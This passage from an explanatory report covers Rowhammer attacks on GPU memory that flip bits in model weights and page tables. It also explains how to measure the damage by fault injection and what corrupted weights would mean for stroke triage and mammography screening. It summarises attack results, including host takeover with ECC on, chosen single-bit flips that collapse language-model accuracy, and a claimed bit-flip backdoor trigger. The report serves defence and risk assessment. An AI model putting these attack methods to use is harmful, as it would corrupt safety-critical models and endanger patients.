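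One silent error shows that silent corruption can happen, but it isn't enough to estimate a rate. On both the A6000 and the A5000, double errors outnumbered triple ones by roughly a hundred to one, so a careless attacker would probably crash the GPU many times before corrupting anything silently. A careful attacker might avoid those crashes, since Lin and colleagues report that they could locate exploitable double and triple errors in about four days without causing them.

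Press reports also disagree about whether the attack can take over the host computer when ECC is on. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, writes that the researchers did not manage to demonstrate arbitrary code execution. The Next Web reports a takeover of all four cards with ECC on. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the researchers gained root access with ECC enabled, which agrees with the paper. Lin and colleagues gained it on the A6000 in two ways:

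- With the silent error, they took over the host even though the IOMMU was on, by following the method of GPUBreach.
- With detected double errors, they took over the host only when the IOMMU was off. The driver took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program after an error, and the takeover needed less than one. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable.

The demonstration used only one card, and the route through detected errors assumed that the attacker already knew where the host stores a program's access rights. The experimenters corrupted page tables, not model weights, but control of the page tables gives access to the weights, so the result matters for model integrity.

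The attack can also put a card out of service. On these four cards, a single uncorrectable error ends every program on the GPU, and the operator has to reset it. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one such error an hour, although The Next Web and CyberInsider give one every two hours. If each reset takes 0.3 hours, as in one study of data-centre GPUs, the hourly rate would make the card unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the A6000 had also used up the spare rows in one bank and flagged itself as defective. In a hospital, this would leave long gaps in the worklist's scores, which is disruptive but at least visible.

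No use of GPUThor outside the laboratory is publicly known. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm that tracks security threats, said in its 28 August bulletin that it had found no reported evidence of active exploitation. This is limited reassurance, because victims of silent corruption may not notice it. The Toronto group plans to release the attack code on 15 November 2026, which will make the attack easier to repeat. The code for GPUBreach is already public.

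### Which cards are affected

The experiments give a list of cards on which researchers have caused flips, but no list of safe ones:

| Card | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Thousands of flips per bank |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | 1,171 flips |
| RTX 3080 (laptop version), A10, L4, L40, workstation cards of the Ada generation | GDDR6 | No flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips |
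| A30, A100 | HBM2, HBM2e | No flips |

The negative results come from GPUHammer and GPUThor, and most are from tests of 1 GB of memory on each card. The memory may resist Rowhammer, or it may be vulnerable to a different attack. On the A6000, four banks yielded eight flips in 2025 and 57,247 a year later, which is a reason to be cautious about the negative results. Memory chips also vary by manufacturer, and Lin and colleagues could identify the manufacturer only for the A6000 (Samsung). Another A6000 with different chips might behave differently.

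Some newer cards, including the H100 and the RTX 5090, have an additional error-correcting code inside the memory chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature use it automatically. The code probably hides isolated flips, but it could still fail if several occur in one block. Neither the H100 nor the RTX 5090 appears in the GPUHammer or GPUThor tests. The Next Web states that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the paper lists no GDDR7 card.

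AMD also uses GDDR6. In December 2025, after hearing from Lin and colleagues, it published an advisory listing several Radeon product families that use the affected memory type. The advisory notes that AMD supports ECC for GDDR6 but does not recommend a particular setting. It reports no bit flips on AMD cards.

It is unclear whether medical imaging systems ship with the affected cards, because the researchers and vendors identify the graphics cards but not the scanners, servers and reading workstations that contain them. A hospital has to ask each supplier for the card model, its memory type and whether ECC is on. It should also ask who may change the ECC setting, because the hospital may not be allowed to reconfigure a medical device itself.

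A routine vulnerability scan is unlikely to answer these questions, because GPUThor has no CVE number, the identifier that scanners use to look up known vulnerabilities (OSG, 2026). OSG, a network of shared research computers, summarised NVIDIA's August guidance for its members. It also says that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, since the weakness is in the hardware.

### Error correction and its cost

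ECC is still the first protection to switch on. It stops GPUHammer and the three attacks of April 2026, and it makes GPUThor much harder. On the A6000, it reduced tens of thousands of usable flips in four banks to one silent error and 94 reported errors. It also corrects most accidental flips, which most hospitals are more likely to face than an attack.

ECC only modestly reduces the A6000's speed and usable memory. The GPUHammer paper reports that ECC takes up 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 GB of 48. Lin and colleagues found that it reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10%. If a mammogram takes two seconds to score, a 10% slowdown adds a fifth of a second, which no radiologist would notice. A bank that has to approve thousands of payments a second may need about a tenth more hardware. A large language model that only just fits on the card may no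 longer fit with ECC on.

An administrator can turn ECC on with NVIDIA's management tool and a restart, if the card supports it and the owner allows the change. The cloud provider in the GPUThor tests did not allow it, and other providers let customers turn ECC off. A contract for rented GPUs should therefore specify the ECC setting, and the operator should check it on the running card after each restart.

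Stronger error-correcting codes would cover more of the remaining gap. *GPUThor* recommends codes such as Chipkill, which can correct several wrong bits from the same chip, or memory that counts each row's activations and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both require hardware changes, so buyers can look for them in their next card but can't add them to one already in use.

### Keeping other programs away

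All these attacks require the attacker to run code on the GPU. Someone who can only submit a mammogram or a card payment for scoring can't do that unless a separate software flaw allows it. The most effective protection is therefore to control which programs run on the GPU.

Giving a model its own GPU prevents another customer from attacking its weights as in GPUHammer, but it doesn't protect against untrusted code on the same machine. The takeover with ECC on assumed a single-tenant GPU and an attacker that was only an unprivileged program. According to The Next Web, such a program might arrive through a model downloaded from the internet, a package that a training script installs, or an AI agent with permission to run code. A hospital that runs applications from several vendors on one GPU is also sharing it. Even if all the vendors are reputable, a compromise of one application could reach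 the others.

If tenants must share a GPU, partitioning it is safer than time-slicing, which divides the processor's time but leaves the tenants' data side by side in memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available only on some cards, also divides the memory, so tenants don't have data in the same bank. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode goes further and assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine. Lin and colleagues conclude that both would stop GPUHammer's attack on another tenant's data, but they did not test attacks in those environments. Neither protects a model from hostile code inside its own partition or virtual machine.

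The IOMMU protects the host computer. It blocks GDDRHammer, GeForge and the version of GPUThor that relies on detected errors, so it is worth enabling, and it is often off by default on Ubuntu Linux. It does not stop bits from flipping in GPU memory, so a model's weights are as exposed with it as without it. According to OSG's summary of NVIDIA's guidance, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the host takeover. The GPUThor experiment with the silent error suggests that it may not always block the takeover completely.

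### Alerts on error counts

NVIDIA also recommends that administrators monitor corrected and uncorrected memory errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, in which the card replaces a faulty row with a spare. An attack on a card with ECC should leave many of these signs. With ECC off, the A6000 produced about 1,500 bit flips an hour under the most effective test conditions, and ECC would have corrected and counted most of them. Accidental errors affected only about one GPU in twenty in the supercomputer logs, so a hospital with ten GPUs can investigate every burst of errors.

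The alert has to come early because, as Lin and colleagues found, the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. At the rate above, this could happen within hours, so a monthly report might show a modest total even after a long attack. Reading the counter every minute and alerting on a sudden increase would avoid this. Row remapping is a less complete signal because only detected, uncorrectable errors trigger it.

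A burst doesn't prove that anyone is attacking, since a failing cell can also cause one. In either case, the operator's first step is to take the card out of service and start the model from a verified copy on another one. The operator can then check which programs were running when the count rose. Leaving the model in place would be a mistake even if every error was counted as corrected, because the silent triple error on the A6000 was also counted that way.

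## Measuring how much damage a changed weight does

A risk estimate depends on how often weights change and how much harm each change does. An operator can measure the harm by fault injection, which means deliberately changing bits in a test copy of the model and comparing its outputs with those of the undamaged original. Ordinary software can write a wrong value into a weight, so the test doesn't require a neutron beam or Rowhammer code.

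### Choosing which bits to flip

A tester first chooses a fault model, an assumption about which bits change and how many change together. Flipping one random bit per trial represents an accidental memory error on a machine without ECC. If ECC is on, the silent errors that reach the model mostly involve three or more bits in one block, so the tester should flip several neighbouring bits at once. For a deliberate attack, the tester needs to measure the damage from the worst bit anyone can find, which random trials don't estimate.

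The number of flipped bits matters even when the flips are random. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into Phi, a Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion weights, while it answered 13 sets of test questions. Its average accuracy was 65.5% without a fault, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two in the same weight. The second flip more than doubled the drop in accuracy, so tests that flip only one bit can understate the harm from errors that ECC misses.

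Testers can also inject faults at different levels. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bit flips in a model's weights and intermediate results, in the GPU's instructions as they run, and in a simulation of the processor's circuits. Simulation can be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and it requires chip designs that manufacturers rarely publish for their latest products. Changing a weight in software is enough to test a fault in a stored weight, but flipping bits in running instructions gives a more realistic picture of a processor that miscalculates.

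### The procedure

With the fault model settled, the test itself is simple:

1. Copy the deployed model to a separate machine, in the number format that the live system uses.
2. Run a labelled test set through the undamaged copy twice and record every output. The two runs should match.
3. Pick a weight and a bit at random, record which they are, and flip the bit.
4. Run the same test set again and record every output, including crashes and undefined values.
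5. Restore the original weights and compare their hash with the recorded one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a number of trials fixed in advance.

The number format belongs in the first step because it affects both the size of the errors and the starting accuracy. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested INT8 weights and compared each damaged model with an undamaged one converted to integers in the same way, so that they did not blame the flip for accuracy lost in the conversion. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, which also needs to be turned off for testing. Huang and colleagues did this so that the same question always produced the same answer.

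The random choice in step 3 should cover everything the system stores for the model. Researchers often leave parts out. For example, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped bits only in the INT8 weights, not in the scale factors. A vendor who quotes a harmful share from such a test has not measured the risk from altered scale factors.

### Why the average is not enough

Most published results are averages, which can hide rare but severe failures. A single flip lowered Phi's accuracy by about 1.6 points on average. That could mean every flip lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points, or that about one flip in 40 reduces it to zero and the rest have no effect.

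Another of Huang and colleagues' experiments suggests that a few flips cause most of the damage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi scored 84.0% without faults. Random flips in its intermediate results reduced its average score to 82.7%, but flips of the top exponent bit alone reduced it to 62.8%. That bit is one of sixteen in the FP16 format, and a sixteenth of its 21-point loss is 1.3 points, nearly all of the average loss from random flips.

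Liu and Chen measured how the damage varied across 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, flipping well over 100,000 random bits in each. They used perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. It stayed near normal in most trials, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it exceeded 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442. They searched some of the failed trials for the cause and found single bits that could reproduce the collapse alone.

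A useful report gives the mean damage, the worst trial, and the share of trials above each level of damage. It should also give the margin of error. With 26 failures in 500 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 7.5%.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a tester makes n random flips and none does harm. Harmful flips may still exist, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing in 1983 that zero observed events don't justify a conclusion of zero risk. If a share p of all possible flips is harmful, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the harmful share:

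p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because −ln(0.05) is very close to 3. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, −ln(α)/n, for a confidence level of 1 − α.

| Random trials, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The exact minimum for a bound below 0.1% is 2,995 trials, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to audit false alarms. If one run of the test set takes a minute, the trials take about 50 hours.

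The bound holds only if the tester fixes the number of trials beforehand and draws each flip independently. A tester who stops as soon as the results look good can't claim the bound, and one who flips 3,000 bits in a single layer can't claim it for the whole model. The bound also applies only to the fault model and weights tested, so a retrained model needs a new test.

The rule also helps when reading vendors' claims. Liu and Chen propose a defence for language models and report no failures in 1,000 trials with random flips. This is good evidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below 0.3%, but the result is also compatible with a rate of 0.2%.

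If some trials do harm, the tester can estimate the harmful share directly. Estimating it to within one percentage point at 99% confidence takes up to about 16,600 trials, and separate estimates for each layer and bit position take many times more. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by grouping the values in each layer according to how much a flip would change them, then concentrating the trials on groups that are common or hard to predict. For the weights of ResNet8, a small image classifier, this method took 79,426 flips and an hour and a half on an H100 GPU, compared with 753,050 flips and over 14 hours for an earlier method. Six layers of a small vision transformer still took nearly 16 hours. The paper validates the method only for FP32 weights, so an operator with an INT8 model would have to check that it still works.

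### *Terminal Brain Damage* and the worst bit

Even a tight bound on how often random bit flips cause harm gives little reassurance about an attack. A classifier with 25 million FP16 weights has 400 million bits. If flipping any one of 0.1% of them would cause harm, an attacker has 400,000 to choose from and needs to find and flip only one.

In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how much damage a changed weight does. Earlier work had suggested that neural networks tolerate errors well. One image classifier lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. Hong and colleagues instead tested what a single bit flip in each weight could do, using 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits reduced accuracy by more than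 10% of its original value, for example from 80% to below 72%.

The researchers flipped every bit of every weight in the eight smallest models. The same test on VGG16, a network with 138 million weights, would have taken 942 days on their computers, so for the five largest models they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 weights and used only a tenth of the test images. Between 40% and 50% of the weights were vulnerable in nearly all the models, and in most models at least one flip reduced accuracy by more than 90%.

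Hong and colleagues found that 42.1% of the weights in VGG16 were vulnerable, but usually through only one of their 32 bits. They divided 42.1% by 32 to estimate that a random flip has at least a 1.32% chance of causing serious damage. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can succeed every time. Lin and colleagues later produced similar collapses in accuracy with real Rowhammer flips on a GPU.

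At the higher of the two error rates from the cluster logs, 1,000 installations of a 51 MB model with ECC off would have about five flips a year in total. If 1.32% of flips are harmful, that is one harmful flip every 15 years across all 1,000 installations. A tester who made only 100 random flips in a model like this would have a 26% chance of seeing no harm, and might wrongly report that the model was immune.

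### Language models and other transformers

Recent experiments on language models show the same gap between random and chosen flips. Huang and colleagues tested random flips in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights stored in FP16. The average score across the models fell by at most 1.9 percentage points on any set of multiple-choice questions and 5 points on a set of programming tasks. A model writing a long answer reuses the damaged weight for each new word, so the error has more chances to do harm.

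Deliberately chosen bit flips can do far more damage than random ones. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of language models to near zero, with both BF16 and INT8 weights. Large models were not reliably safer than small ones.

Not every flip that an attacker might choose succeeds, however. Wang and colleagues used five published methods to select 64 flips each for three language models with INT8 weights, and tested every flip separately on 1,140 multiple-choice questions. Adding up the five methods gives 320 tests per model:

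| Relative loss of accuracy | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 235 | 315 | 197 |
| 10% to 50% | 83 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% or more | 2 | 3 | 120 |

Gemma withstood nearly all the flips, but more than a third of them reduced Mistral's accuracy by at least half. Wang and colleagues don't know exactly why, so an operator can't assume that a new model will behave like a familiar one of similar size.

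Testing the base model doesn't replace testing the product built on it. Wang and colleagues repeated the flips in models that combine these language models with an image reader. In one set of 64 flips, most had reduced Llama's accuracy by less than half, but all 64 reduced the combined models' accuracy by at least half. Hong and colleagues found that when image classifiers reuse the layers of a public model, every vulnerable weight in the reused layers stays vulnerable.

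### What decides the outcome

The most important factor is the bit's position. In the FP32 models that Hong and colleagues tested, nearly all the serious damage came from the exponent, especially its top bit. The next few exponent bits hardly mattered because they are already 1 in most trained weights. The direction of the flip also matters. In a small digit classifier, all 28,902 flips that did serious damage changed a 0 to a 1, while a flip from 1 to 0 can only shrink a weight.

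The sign of the weight explains why only about half of the weights were vulnerable. Many networks pass each unit's total through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a positive weight becomes enormous, the huge total passes to the next layer, but if a negative weight becomes enormous, the total is usually negative and ReLU replaces it with zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share of one model rose from 50% to 99%.

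The damage also depends on the input that the weight multiplies. The harmful bits that Liu and Chen traced all affected weights that multiply the same input. Its values reached about 6, while neighbouring inputs mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of these weights has about 30 times the effect of the same error in a weight on a neighbouring input.

Later layers can sometimes absorb an error. Huang and colleagues found that faults in intermediate results did slightly more harm in the last three or four blocks of a language model, because few layers remained to dampen them. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each input, so a changed weight has no effect on inputs that don't use it. When a weight changed, a larger Phi model of this type lost 0.7 points on a set of science questions, while the ordinary version lost 1.4.

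Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most resilient number format, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Hong and colleagues likewise found that low-precision weights reduced the vulnerable share of a digit classifier from 50% to between 1% and 2%. But the chosen bit flips that damaged Mistral were all in INT8 weights, so integers make harmful bits rarer without eliminating them. The ranking also doesn't account for the fact that BF16's largest errors are easier to detect.

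Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, helped very little. In one image classifier, adding it along with another common training technique reduced the vulnerable share only from 47% to 46%. In normal use, it rescales by fixed averages recorded during training, so it doesn't shrink a sudden spike. Capping each unit's output does limit spikes. When Hong and colleagues set the cap at 6, the vulnerable share of another classifier fell from 47% to 3%. Adding such a cap often means retraining the model from scratch, so a hospital or bank would have to ask the vendor for it rather than add it to a finished product.

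### Sorting the results by how visible they are

Chai and colleagues sort trials into three standard classes: masked faults, which leave the output unchanged; detected unrecoverable errors, which end in a crash; and silent data corruption. They count any change in the output text as silent corruption. For someone who has to choose checks, this class is too broad, because some silent errors are obvious to anyone who looks at the outputs and others are nearly impossible to notice. The tester can divide them using the outputs recorded in step 4:

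| Outcome | What the test record contains |
|---|---|
| Invalid or constant output | Undefined values, blank answers, or the same score for nearly every input |
| Large visible shift | Valid and varied outputs, but a relative accuracy loss above 10% |
| Small or confined loss | Changed outputs for some inputs, with a smaller loss overall |

The 10% is Hong and colleagues' threshold, and a hospital or bank may need a stricter one.

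Invalid or constant output is the easiest damage to catch, because a simple rule can reject an undefined score or raise an alarm when every case gets the same score. Wang and colleagues tested one set of 64 flips on Llama, and 25 of them made the model give the same output to at least 90% of the questions, often a blank or a line break. The repeated output can also be a valid answer. In another set of 64, at least 14 flips made Llama give the same answer to more than half of the questions, usually "A", while its accuracy fell by less than 10%. Counting how often each answer appears would reveal this damage sooner than measuring accuracy.

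A changed weight can greatly reduce a model's accuracy while each output still looks normal. In Mistral, at least 31 of 64 flips reduced accuracy by half or more without making any single answer dominate. A check for blank or repeated answers would miss these faults, but a short test with known answers would expose them.

Damage is hardest to find when it is small or limited to certain inputs. Hong and colleagues looked for bit flips that would make a classifier mislabel one chosen image while its overall accuracy fell by less than 5%. They found such flips in all three models they tried, including thousands for some pairs of categories in one model. A language model can also lose accuracy while still writing fluently. *SilentStriker* (2025) reports that about 20 chosen flips in an INT8 model sharply reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems, while its answers read almost as naturally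 as before.

To catch confined losses in a fault-injection test, the tester should compare each output with the undamaged model's output for the same input. Accuracy alone can hide changes, because a flip that corrects one wrong answer and spoils one right answer leaves accuracy the same. The size of the test set limits what this comparison can detect. By the rule of three, a flip that changes the result for none of 500 randomly chosen images could still affect up to 0.6% of the images the model processes in use.

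## What altered weights would do to medical imaging systems

How much a wrong score from an imaging model harms a patient depends on how the hospital uses it. If a radiologist reads every scan, the score may change only the order in which scans are read. If the hospital uses the score to decide how many radiologists read a scan, a wrong score can remove a check that might have caught the error. An assessor therefore needs to know how a department uses its model before judging how much an altered weight matters.

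### Triage that reorders a worklist

Some hospitals use a model to move urgent scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. In stroke care, the model looks for a blocked large artery on a CT scan and alerts the team that can remove the clot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, describes a trial of such a system in four stroke centres. Among 243 treated patients, the alerts and a group messaging service together brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. The trial had too few patients to measure the effect on recovery, so it doesn't show how much harm a lost alert does.

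If an altered weight makes the model miss a blockage, the scan stays in its usual place in the queue and the patient loses roughly those 11 minutes. The delay could be longer if false alarms push the scan back, or if staff have stopped checking the queue. A radiologist still reads the scan, finds the blockage and can see that no alert came. One missed alert is weak evidence of tampering, because an unaltered model also misses some blockages, but a stroke team that records missed alerts could spot an abrupt increase. False alarms are easier to notice, since a radiologist opens the scan at once and finds no blockage.

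### A second reader beside a radiologist

Many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A model can join them as a third reader or replace one of them.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a cautious use of AI in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the model's result. If the model's score exceeded a set limit, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A corrupted model could waste the meeting's time with unnecessary cases or fail to flag cancers that both radiologists missed, but it couldn't influence the radiologists' own readings.

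Replacing a radiologist with the model removes more protection. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the same trial also tested this arrangement, which halved the independent human readings and preserved cancer detection. If an altered weight made the model call every mammogram normal, each woman would in effect have one reader, while her record showed two. The people who settle disagreements between readers would be most likely to notice, because cases flagged only by the model would suddenly stop reaching them. Their caseload rose by 38% in the trial when the model replaced a radiologist. If the altered model still flagged some of these cases, the change would be much harder to notice.

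### Deciding which scans get one human reader

The MASAI trial in Sweden gave a model more influence. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's first safety analysis. The trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas.

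This reduced the number of readings by 44%. In the AI group, 92% of examinations scored 1 to 9. The 7.2% that scored 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers that screening detected.

The latest results, from the full trial of 105,934 women, appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, so the AI group did no worse by the trial's criterion. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. These results are good reasons to adopt the design with a sound model, but they can't show what would happen if the model's weights changed.

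Suppose an altered weight lowers the score of a visible cancer from 10 to 4. Only one radiologist then reads the examination, with a reassuring score and without the marks that would have pointed to the tumour. In the trial, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, compared with one in 14 at a score of 10. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly because they expected this to make them more alert to high-risk cases and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. A falsely low score could therefore make the radiologist less likely to notice the cancer.

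That radiologist is the only person who could catch the error at the time. If she misses the cancer, it may grow until the woman finds a lump or attends her next screening, a year and a half to two years later. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, generally have a worse prognosis than those found by screening. The hospital would also be slow to notice the problem from its interval cancers, since the trial enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its interval cancer rates in January 2026.

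The software failed to produce a score for 306 women in the AI group, so two radiologists read their images, as is standard. A corrupted model that still returns a valid score doesn't trigger this fallback.

Scores can also be too high. If too many examinations score 10, radiologists lose time to unnecessary second readings. Readers in the trial were also told to recall women for further tests if their risk was in the top 1%, except in obvious false alarms, so inflated scores might cause some healthy women needless tests and worry.

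How soon anyone would notice depends on the pattern of errors. In an average week of the trial, the AI group had about 593 examinations. About 43 of these scored 10, and radiologists found cancer in about 3 of those 43. If an altered weight pushed every score below 10, the double-reading list would be empty within a day. If it shuffled the scores among patients, the list would stay its normal length, but radiologists would find about one cancer a month on it instead of three a week. An experienced team would probably become suspicious within weeks.

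### Why accuracy can hide a failure

Because few screened women have cancer, overall accuracy is a poor way to detect that a model has been altered. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, which is close to the detection rate in MASAI's AI group. A model that always answers "no cancer" would be right about the other 994, giving it 99.4% accuracy even though it misses every cancer.

The table compares this model with one that flags 85% of cancers and 7.2% of all examinations, roughly as Transpara did at a score of 10. In the middle column, sensitivity falls to 65% while the number of false alarms stays the same.

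| Per 1,000 women | Sound model | Reduced sensitivity | Always "no cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, out of 6 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Healthy women flagged | 66.9 | 66.9 | 0 |
| Flag rate | 7.20% | 7.08% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 93.1% | 99.4% |

The useless model, which flags nothing, has the highest accuracy because it raises no false alarms. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would see an improvement when its model failed completely. If it also monitored the flag rate, it would detect the failure immediately, because the rate drops from 7.2% to zero.

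But the partial loss would barely change the flag rate. If sensitivity fell by 20 percentage points, the system would miss another 1.2 of the 6 cancers per 1,000 women, which would lower the flag rate by 0.12 percentage points. With 593 examinations a week, the expected number of flags would fall from 42.7 to 42.0. The weekly count already varies by about 6 in either direction by chance, so nobody would see the change on a weekly chart.

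Over a year at this pace, the altered model would miss about 37 women with cancer whom the original would have flagged. An altered weight could plausibly have such a narrow effect, for example by weakening the model's response to calcium deposits but not to solid lumps. Hong and colleagues found similarly narrow effects in ordinary image classifiers.

The recall rate, the share of women whom radiologists call back for tests, is no better for this purpose. MASAI's organisers watched for a fall below 2.1%, the average before the trial, because it could mean that radiologists were missing cancers. The rate in the AI group was 2.2%, or about 13 women a week, and that number varies by 3 or 4 by chance. Even if radiologists missed every cancer that the altered model no longer flagged, the weekly number would fall by less than one.

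### Bit-flip experiments on medical models

Two papers by largely the same group provide most of the direct evidence on bit flips in medical classifiers. Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, tested MedMamba, a classifier built on a recent alternative to the transformer. They trained it separately on ten sets of images from MedMNIST, a public collection of small, low-resolution medical images. They then flipped 1 to 16 bits at random in the weights, repeated this with different random choices, and averaged the accuracy. Four of the ten sets show the range:

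| Images | No flip | 1 flip | 4 flips | 16 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 88.46% | 87.08% | 85.54% | 54.52% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 93.27% | 90.11% | 87.07% | 59.94% |
| Retinal scans | 91.80% | 85.08% | 76.04% | 43.33% |
| Colon tissue | 89.72% | 81.73% | 72.25% | 32.32% |

Across all ten sets, one flip reduced accuracy by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The column for one flip is the most relevant to accidents because, judging by the cluster logs, even a single flip in a small model is unlikely in any given year. Sixteen flips are more plausible in an attack. The experimenters also searched for damaging cases and report that a single flip could reduce accuracy nearly to the level of guessing.

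The losses may be larger than an ordinary memory error would cause. The test procedure can confine bit flips to a chosen region of bits, and if the experimenters left out the harmless low-order bits, the average damage would be higher than from flips spread evenly over the whole weight.

Flips in the first layer, which turns patches of the image into numbers, generally did more damage than flips in the last. Four flips in the first layer alone reduced accuracy on colon tissue to 52%, compared with 70% for four flips in the last layer alone. Errors in the first layer affect every later layer, and this model apparently didn't compensate for them.

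The earlier paper looked at deliberately chosen flips. Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Hammering the Diagnosis*, adapted four public image models to classify photographs of skin lesions. All four started with an accuracy of between 91% and 92%:

| Model | Accuracy after the flips |
|---|---|
| Swin Transformer (Tiny) | 90.97% |
| MobileViT | 86.83% |
| ResNet18 | 63.55% |
| DeiT-S | 10.31% |

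Models that were almost equally accurate before the flips differed greatly in accuracy afterwards, so a hospital can't tell from a product's clinical accuracy how well it would withstand altered weights.

The paper also claims that bit flips can plant a hidden trigger, so that a small mark on an image makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. This claim is harder to assess because the paper reports the same MobileViT figure, about 82.5%, as accuracy in one place and as the attack's success rate in another. Despite the paper's title, the experiments changed bits in software and did not use Rowhammer on the memory of a working medical system.

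There is even less evidence on how altered weights affect segmentation models, which outline an organ or tumour pixel by pixel. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) covers faults in such networks in embedded systems, but not in medical ones. An altered weight might shift a tumour's outline by a few millimetres, which could change a measured volume or a radiotherapy plan without looking obviously wrong. How often this would happen is unknown.

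This evidence only weakly supports claims about any particular product. The two medical papers used benchmark images and mainly reported accuracy, which is a poor guide to how many cancers a model would miss in screening. Neither tested full-resolution mammograms on a commercial system such as Transpara. The papers are a good reason for a hospital to ask its vendor for fault-injection results, but their percentages can't replace those results.

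### Whether radiologists catch wrong output

No published reader study appears to have used output from a model with corrupted weights. The closest available evidence comes from several studies that gave clinicians incorrect AI output from other sources.

In a recent study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model, some of them deliberately wrong. The residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of 150 readings when the estimate was correct and in 67.3% of another 150 when it was wrong. The drop was concentrated among residents early in their training. Part of the gap may come from correct estimates helping the residents, so wrong estimates alone could do less harm than the gap suggests.

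Radiologists can also be sceptical of AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in January 2026, a radiologist read each mammogram after either an AI system or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold used.

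Experienced readers also seem less likely to be misled by false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

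A missing mark may be more dangerous, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look again. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than normal practice, but a corrupted low score would put readers in the same situation.

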